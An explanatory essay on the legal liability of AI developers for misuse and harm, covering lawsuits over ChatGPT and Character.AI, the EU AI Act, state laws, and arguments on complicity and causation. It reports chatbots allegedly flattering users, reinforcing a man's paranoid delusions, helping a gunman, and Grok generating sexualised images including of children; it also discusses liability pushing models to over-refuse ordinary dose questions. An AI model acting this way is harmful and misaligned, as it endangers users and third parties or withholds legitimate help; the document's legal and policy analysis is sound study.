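A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT identified the accused gunman's firearms from photos, explained how to operate them and told him how many victims would attract national attention, according to News4Jax (2026). She also says that ChatGPT reinforced his beliefs and that nothing flagged the conversations for human review. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked the court to dismiss the case. Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

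Two more suits, one on behalf of a user and one on behalf of a third party, arose from the same ChatGPT conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The executor of Adams' estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, in what Fortune (2025) described as the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI separately in federal court. Both plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's paranoid delusions, and Lyons says it convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

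A judge in San Francisco has grouped together twelve cases against OpenAI, including Adams, Raine and Shamblin. In asking the court to coordinate the cases, plaintiffs discussed eight of them, five about deaths. They allege that OpenAI made users psychologically dependent on ChatGPT through its memory of intimate details, its human-like manner and its flattery. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs as saying that four of the eight also involve negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use the violation of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. The plaintiffs in those four cases may be relying on California's criminal laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter, which the request cites.

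Plaintiffs keep filing new cases. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of them, announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another case, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT helped a North Carolina woman plan her husband's murder.

### What judges have ruled

Judges have mostly decided whether and where these cases can continue. The first important ruling involved Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with one of its chatbots, killed himself. On 21 May 2025 the judge rejected the company's argument that software can't be a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, and let most of the claims proceed.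 When a defendant asks for dismissal, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court did not find that the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

The judge also refused to certify an immediate appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but they can follow it if they find it persuasive.

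The San Francisco ruling, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), was narrower. Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on 3 February that the twelve cases go forward together and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the bank that represents Adams' estate opposed it. The order did not address whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused anyone's death.

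OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons' suit because Adams' estate was making similar claims in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that the two cases might have different answers. OpenAI's knowledge of the risk that ChatGPT would lead a user to harm himself may have differed from its knowledge of the risk that he would harm someone else. The law firm Hagens Berman, which represents Lyons, accurately lists the result as a denied motion to dismiss, but the motion was about the overlap between the cases, not OpenAI's liability.

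A court can also order a developer to restrict a user's access before anyone has proved a tort. In April a judge temporarily required OpenAI to keep the account of Doe's ex-boyfriend locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so complying took little effort. A similar order would be useless against the publisher of an open-weight model.

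### Negligence or strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, thinks negligence law is too weak for advanced AI. Developers don't yet know how to make their models reliably safe, so serious risks can remain even after they have taken every precaution a court would require. Under negligence, victims bear the losses from those risks. Weil would hold developers strictly liable by treating some AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to weigh the remaining risk themselves, and they know far more about their models than a jury does.

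Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do although they receive only part of the benefit. If the check in the earlier example costs users $1.5 million, it does more harm than good overall. But a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $5 million in damages without the check and only $4 million in damages and costs with it, so it would add the check unless enough unhappy users took their money elsewhere. Ramakrishnan also gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it would probably make the model refuse far too often.

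Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular question. A company could accept the subsidy and still have its model refuse to discuss doses, because each answer would risk liability. A subsidy precise enough to reward individual answers would be very hard to run.

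Ramakrishnan also describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for that theft, which few people would want. A rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, would avoid this result. However, US courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. This obstacle may be smaller for a hosted model because the developer runs it, although the developer could still argue that the danger came from the user.

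Both kinds of liability work badly if the developer can't pay. Suppose the developer in the example had only $100 million. The check would reduce its expected payments by $600,000, so it would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on it. To address this, Weil proposes that courts could impose punitive damages after a smaller accident that might easily have become a catastrophe, while the company can still pay.

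### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can be too hard to prove and proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine. Suppose a chatbot confirms a delusional man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Under ordinary negligence law, her family would need evidence of what the developer did wrong in training or testing the model. Under the proposed doctrine, the chatbot's behaviour alone would be enough evidence of the developer's carelessness to get the case to a jury. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, and the jury could still find that the developer had been careful. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

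Ramakrishnan contrasts this with a lawyer who truthfully tells a model he is researching AI liability, asks it about suicide, and later uses an answer to kill himself. The model did nothing obviously wrong, so his family would have to prove carelessness in the usual way. The doctrine therefore helps plaintiffs most when the model behaved badly towards an ordinary user, and less when a user lied to get help that looked innocent.

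Courts would also have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behaviour would be a tort or crime if a person did it, whether it violates society's clear expectations of safety, or whether it contradicts the developer's intentions. The last test could penalise a developer for publishing precise standards, because each standard would give plaintiffs something to compare the model's behaviour with. Ramakrishnan partly addresses this by also counting intentions that a careful developer would have had.

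### Should only applications bear liability?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would protect the developers of general-purpose models from most of these claims. In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, Ng argued that liability should attach only to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". Ng has compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't make every machine that uses it safe, but the blender's maker can add a lid.

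This argument is reasonable for a harmless component, and courts have accepted something similar for manufacturers whose sound parts end up in someone else's defective product. It also fits a clinic's app that gives patients medical advice without the human review the developer requires. But it would not protect OpenAI in the suits over ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is an application that OpenAI built itself.

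The comparison with a motor's maker is also weaker for models that other companies use through an API, because the developer keeps control after the sale. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never answer for misuse "indefensible", but doesn't try to say exactly how far their liability should extend. Negligence at least lets a court consider what each company could see and change.

Lawsuits could also make developers less willing to look for dangers, because a company that tests its model for a new risk creates records that a plaintiff may later use to prove it knew about the risk. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability after the fact is not enough, and that the government or neutral experts should have the power to check whether developers are investigating and reducing risks.

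## What statutes and regulators require

A negligence suit usually follows an injury, but a statute can require precautions beforehand, and a regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The newest AI statutes mostly concern catastrophes, such as a biological attack, or a few specific harms, such as fake nude images. They leave a lot of ordinary misuse, including most fraud, to older law.

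### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Article 53 requires these companies, which the Act calls providers, to keep technical documentation, explain the model's capabilities and limits to application builders, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties do little to prevent misuse, although builders who know a model's weak points can guard against them.

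Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk of significant harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

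These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

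Many leading developers follow a Code of Practice to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the Act.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Code requires providers to always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Providers must also consider how criminals might exploit the model inside larger software, and leave a safety margin for unlikely but severe harms. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or not release it.

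The Code also requires monitoring after release. Its other safeguards include training the model to refuse, limiting who can use it and releasing it in stages. Developers who host models already did much of this by choice. A signatory that stopped would now have to convince the AI Office that the risk was still acceptable.

Under the Code, a provider that has good reason to suspect its model contributed to even a single death must send the AI Office a first report within ten days.

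Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Code's approach to misuse generally appropriate but doubt that it will work as well for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A filter can block a request for instructions to make an illegal weapon, but it helps much less when each step of a task looks innocent, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Outside evaluators test models only at set intervals, so they may miss misuse that develops slowly.

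The European Commission says the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is an informal discussion with the provider. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the EU to use its full powers and verify what companies tell it. Verification is especially important for misuse, because the main evidence is usually in the developer's own logs.

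### When a builder becomes a provider

A developer that fine-tunes a model can take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the calculations that went into training the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Suppose a company trains a hosted model on 5,000 customer-service emails of about 500 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text) and goes through them three times, for a total of about 7.5 million tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each of the model's parameters, so a model with 200 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

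The original developer therefore remains the provider of nearly every model its customers fine-tune. However, the test measures the amount of training rather than the danger it creates, so a company that weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples would still not become a provider.

A builder can more easily become the provider of an AI system, a term that in the Act includes finished applications. Some uses, such as ranking job applicants, make a system high-risk, which brings strict duties on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A builder that adapts a general chatbot for such a use becomes the provider of the high-risk system.

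The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system in this way. SpaceXSI's ban on automated decisions about jobs might be clear enough to exempt it. Anthropic allows applicant ranking with human review, so it would probably have to cooperate. These rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

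Usage policies may also protect developers less than they expect. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a provider can keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category only by excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the instructions or contracts suggested that such uses were possible.

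### Grok's sexualised images and the EU's new ban

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI (now SpaceXSI), which owned both Grok and X, first limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Because xAI hosted the model, it could have blocked those edits before the scandal.

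Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later and soon demanded that xAI stop producing the images. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of revenue.

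The British and EU laws mainly regulate platforms, so it mattered that Grok was part of X. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate Grok's stand-alone service for creating illegal images, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

The EU later amended the AI Act to ban nudification apps. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the ban to the Grok scandal and reports that Parliament refused to agree to a wider package without it. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according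 to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

A general-purpose image model can fall under this ban even if nobody designed it to undress people. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that the ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent such images. The safeguards must allow for foreseeable misuse and correct any observed or reported misuse. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A developer that ignores reports could therefore break the law because of what its users do, which is rare among these statutes.

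The EU's ban on AI nudification will work best against companies that want to stay in business in Europe. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as Grok. National authorities supervise most others, and they may struggle even to find the owner of a small site that runs an open-weight model.

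### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A model already on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules until its developer substantially modifies it. Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to avoid compensating victims, though the directive imposes no fines.

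The directive treats software as a product, even if people only use it over the internet. In the US, whether software counts as a product is still in dispute in the private suits against OpenAI. Under the directive, if a company builds a hosted model into its own app and a defect in the model makes the app defective, the victim can claim against either that company or the model's developer.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The main change for hosted models is that the new directive removes this defence for software defects that arise while the product is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has such control. The directive also removes the defence if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety.

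The developer of a hosted model therefore keeps this responsibility for as long as it runs the model. If an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users led to an injury, the developer could not defend itself by saying the original version was safe. A company that publishes weights could argue that it lost control of each copy when someone downloaded it, though a court might ask whether the company could still have offered an update.

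A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But that time includes the whole period in which the developer controls the model, so a developer that learns of a serious flaw a year after release can't rely on what it knew at the start.

Claimants should also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help a victim who can't trace a harmful answer to a particular part of the model.

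The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the teacher who lost her savings to fake bank emails could not claim under it.

A patient who stopped taking her tablets because of a chatbot's answer might have a claim under the EU's new product liability directive, but the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It held under the old rules that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's answer to that column, and the patient could reply that the answer shows how the software behaves. Her argument seems stronger if the developer sells the app for medical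 use. Courts have yet to decide the question under the new directive.

The manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim no less because a criminal was involved. The victim must still show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a criminal's success in misusing it would not prove this.

### Frontier-model laws in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are very similar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in these states as elsewhere. The laws apply to frontier models, which SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic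 risks and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also lets California penalise a developer that breaks its published commitments.

The table's information on Illinois comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
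|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties delayed to 2028 |
| Notable duty | Report incidents within 15 days | Report incidents within 72 hours | Pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

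These laws set a high threshold for catastrophe. Under SB 53, a single incident counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve something like expert help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Tumbler Ridge shooting met neither condition.

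SB 53 does require a developer to alert an authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident creates an imminent danger of death. But the law limits these incidents to events like a loss of control over the model or a catastrophe the model helped cause. A user's plan to attack a school would not count, so this law would not have required OpenAI to call the police either.

### California's SB 243 and AB 316

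SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer-service bots are exempt. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring at-risk users to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images.

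A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might count as a companion chatbot, since some people use it as one and its operator would struggle to argue that it can't sustain a relationship. The law protects the user, but not someone the user may attack.

AB 316, also in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the AI for harm it allegedly caused. It requires no precautions and sets no penalty. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so a developer can blame the user, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

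### Which laws reach ordinary misuse

| Law | Ordinary misuse | Catastrophic or large-scale risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Mainly through incident reports | Yes |
| EU ban on sexualised images | Yes, but only this kind | Not its purpose |
| Product Liability Directive | Injuries and damage from defects, but not purely financial losses | Only through claims by individual victims |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No | Yes |
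| SB 243 | Harm to users of companion chatbots | No |
| AB 316 | Removes one defence in any lawsuit | Removes one defence in any lawsuit |

These laws don't cover the man who wrote fake bank emails. Gardhouse and colleagues count large-scale scams among the systemic risks that the Code of Practice covers, but four hundred emails are probably too few to qualify. None of the US statutes would require the developer to look for him. The laws also don't cover the volunteer whose fundraising letter contained an invented promise, because nobody was injured and the assistant was not a companion chatbot.

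Lawmakers can justify expensive audits more easily to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent fraud, and people who commit fraud are already criminally liable. But people are far more likely to encounter fraud than a biological weapon, and developers may be able to stop the fraud cheaply.

### Suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general have tried to fill part of this gap with consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses from deceiving customers. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in what he called the first such suit by a state. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and lacked effective parental controls and age checks, and it seeks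 to hold Altman personally liable.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each state filed separately in its own courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although it knew of dangers such as encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

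The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award damages and civil penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would keep working with experts and the states.

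Consumer-protection claims have an advantage over private suits because a state can often win penalties by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that a particular conversation caused a person's death. This also lets states address harms too small for anyone to sue over individually. But these laws mainly punish false assurances, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less instead of making its model safer.

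### Proposals to widen or limit liability

Florida may go further. On 8 September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier proposed a law to punish companies whose AI products are involved in crimes. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Uthmeier had begun investigating OpenAI in April over the Florida State University shooting, and made the investigation criminal two weeks later. He demanded, among other records, a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT.

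The proposal would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI product, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. A developer that hosts its own model has that control. A cloud company that only sells access might also be liable as a distributor, although it could do much less to change the model.

The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office published no full text and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, which is the most important part. If the law required neither knowledge nor intent, a developer could commit a crime whenever a fraudster's request got past its filters, however good they were. If prosecutors had to prove that staff knew about a crime and let it continue, the law would reach far fewer cases, and companies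 might avoid looking for misuse. A recklessness standard could avoid both problems by punishing companies that ignored an obvious danger.

Florida's legislature can't consider the plan before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session. An earlier bill on companion chatbots would have required age checks, but it died in committee on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026).

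The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill Senator Rachel Ventura introduced in February, would let people sue developers for defective AI design and inadequate warnings. A company that deploys a system would be liable as its developer if it substantially changed the system. It would also be liable if it intentionally misused the system contrary to an express warranty and the misuse caused the harm.

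Another Illinois bill from the same month, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would instead free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol before release. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

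A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that does something criminal without meaningful human intervention. The bill would therefore not have protected OpenAI in the suits over the shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University. Strangely, under the bill, a careless developer whose model helped someone make a chemical weapon could be liable if the weapon killed ten people but not if it killed a hundred.

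The bill's supporters could answer that one catastrophe might bankrupt a developer that had followed every published procedure, and that the shield rewards companies for adopting such procedures. But SB 53 and similar laws would already give companies a reason to adopt them, without requiring victims to give up negligence claims.

The bill's wording also fits hosted models poorly. A developer that deploys its own model would have to describe how it will monitor for critical harm, but would only need to have followed its protocol "prior to the release". Under a literal reading, the developer could stop monitoring the day after release and keep its protection, unless a court found it had been reckless.

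The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315 in July, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Victims can't sue under SB 315 itself, so only the state can enforce those audits.

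## Arguments over where responsibility ends

A developer can comply with every statute and still deserve some blame for what a user did. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed limiting that blame based on what the developer could control, foresee or know, whether the user chose freely, how burdensome prevention would have been, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. Three imaginary cases help to test these limits.

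In the first case, a security tester passes a developer's checks and uses its hacking model honestly for a year. He then gets into debt and uses the model to break into a hospital's payroll system. In the second case, a company builds an invoicing app on a hosted model and turns off an optional fraud filter because it keeps blocking genuine payment reminders. One of the company's customers uses the app to send fake invoices. In the third case, a woman who feels dizzy asks a developer's own chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can, and she has a stroke.

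### Control

People are not usually to blame for things they couldn't influence, but a developer that hosts its model could have influenced all three cases. It could have limited the tester to an agreed list of systems and cut him off at any time. It chose to let builders turn off the fraud filter. It also controlled the model, the app and the warnings that the patient saw, while she controlled only whether to act on the answer.

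Control can't be enough for blame, though, because being able to prevent a harm doesn't always mean that one should have. An electricity company could cut off the house where a burglar charges his drill, but nobody blames it for leaving the power on.

A developer also decides how much control to keep. If it agrees to delete a customer's conversations immediately, it is responsible for that agreement, whether it had a good reason, such as protecting medical records, or only wanted the customer's business.

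### Foreseeability and knowledge

Foreseeability, which courts treat as part of negligence, depends on how one describes the harm. Suppose a developer has verified 10,000 expert testers, and one in 5,000 turns to crime each year. The developer can expect about two criminals a year without knowing who they will be. That is a good reason for precautions that apply to everyone, such as flagging attacks on systems outside a tester's agreed list, but not for suspecting any particular tester before he does anything unusual.

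Once a developer has evidence that a user is misusing a model, it becomes much harder to justify serving that user. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that people can be complicit in a wrong they don't want to happen if they contribute to it and know, or should know, that they are doing so. Christopher Kutz puts more weight on intention in *Complicity* (2000), holding people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, even if their own contribution made no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, where one bomber crew more or less would hardly have mattered.

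The developer and the tester had no common plan, so Kutz's principle would not make the developer a participant in the break-in. Lepora and Goodin's theory fits hosting better. If the developer's staff recognise what the tester is doing and leave his account open, the developer knowingly helps him with each new answer, whatever the staff hope will happen.

In the invoicing case, the developer knows the filter is off, because that is a setting on its own servers, but it doesn't know about the fraudster. It therefore has a reason to ask what the company uses instead of the filter, but not yet to close the account.

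Complicity doesn't fit the patient's case, because there was no other wrongdoer for the developer to help. If a developer's tests show that one in two hundred of its model's answers about medicines is dangerous, it knows enough to improve the model for everyone without knowing anything about her. Not knowing the individual user is a much weaker excuse when the harm comes from the model's mistakes than when it comes from a user's crime.

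### The user's free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observe that people usually stop tracing the causes of a harm when they reach someone who caused it freely and deliberately. On this view, the tester and the fraudster are responsible for their crimes because they both acted that way, and the developer only provided the opportunity.

An exception applies to someone whose job was to guard against that kind of crime. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole a bracelet. The court held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely. A developer takes on a similar job when it tells the public that it can safely offer a dangerous model because it vets and monitors the users. The invoicing company also had this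 kind of job, since it decided which protections its customers' payments would have.

Blaming the criminal does not reduce anyone else's blame. If two night guards fall asleep and a thief walks past them, each guard is to blame for sleeping and the thief is no less guilty. Compensation, however, has to be divided. If the fake invoices cost a shop $30,000, the shop should not recover that amount three times, from the fraudster, the invoicing company and the developer. Companies sometimes argue as if blame were divided in the same way, so that any blame placed on the user reduces their own.

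The patient also made a choice, but it was not an informed one because she relied on a false answer. She would bear more responsibility if the chatbot had told her to ring her doctor first and she had ignored that advice.

### The cost of prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. In the invoicing case, this is probably the app's builder, which knows what its customers' genuine reminders look like and could make a filter with fewer false alarms. In the tester's case, it might be the hospital, if a free software update would have kept him out. But it would be strange to blame the hospital more than the tester, so Calabresi's idea is more useful for deciding who should take precautions next time than who did wrong.

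Some precautions make a model less useful to honest users. If a model refused to discuss medicines, for instance, many patients would lose useful information about side effects. A better precaution would be for the model to explain the possible side effect and tell the patient to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping the medicine. This has almost no downside, so a developer would have little excuse for leaving it out.

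In the tester's case, an automatic alert about unlisted targets would be fairly cheap, but having an employee watch every session would make the service too expensive for small firms. It is reasonable to expect the developer to provide the alert but not the employee.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The tester was skilled and might have broken into the hospital without AI, though more slowly. The fraudster could have typed the invoices himself. The possibility of doing the same harm without AI may defeat a claim for compensation, but it matters less for blame. A locksmith who knowingly opens a door for a burglar does wrong even if the burglar could have forced it open with a crowbar.

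Jonathan Glover explored this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference, but all the villagers go hungry. If making no difference were an excuse, nobody would be to blame for their hunger.

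Developers could make the same excuse. If ten of them were each willing to help a fraudster, each could truthfully say that the fraudster had nine alternatives. A single refusal would make no difference, but he might struggle if all ten refused.

### When open-weight models offer similar help

The argument is more convincing when the alternative is an open-weight model, because no developer can withdraw it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading ones in cybersecurity by about six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If a criminal can download similar help in seven months, a developer might think it pointless to annoy honest customers by blocking it today.

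In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". A restricted model can leak, or someone else can build an equivalent, so limiting one developer's service does little to prevent misuse overall.

One reply is that a delay of six or seven months can be useful. If a developer's newest model finds a flaw in January and only the software's maintainers can use it, they have until about July to fix the flaw before criminals have an equally good tool. By then the developer may have a better model, and a new delay begins. But the delay helps little if nobody fixes the flaws. And if a crime needs only a fixed level of skill, the delay ends permanently once open-weight models reach that level. They can already write a convincing fake invoice, so a fraud filter on a hosted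 model can't keep that ability from anyone determined to have it.

A weaker model may also do less damage. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of targets will make money even if most attempts fail. Suppose a criminal attacks 10,000 websites and succeeds against 2% of them with the best hosted model, but only 0.5% with an open-weight one. The attack may be profitable either way, but blocking the hosted model reduces the number of victims from 200 to 50.

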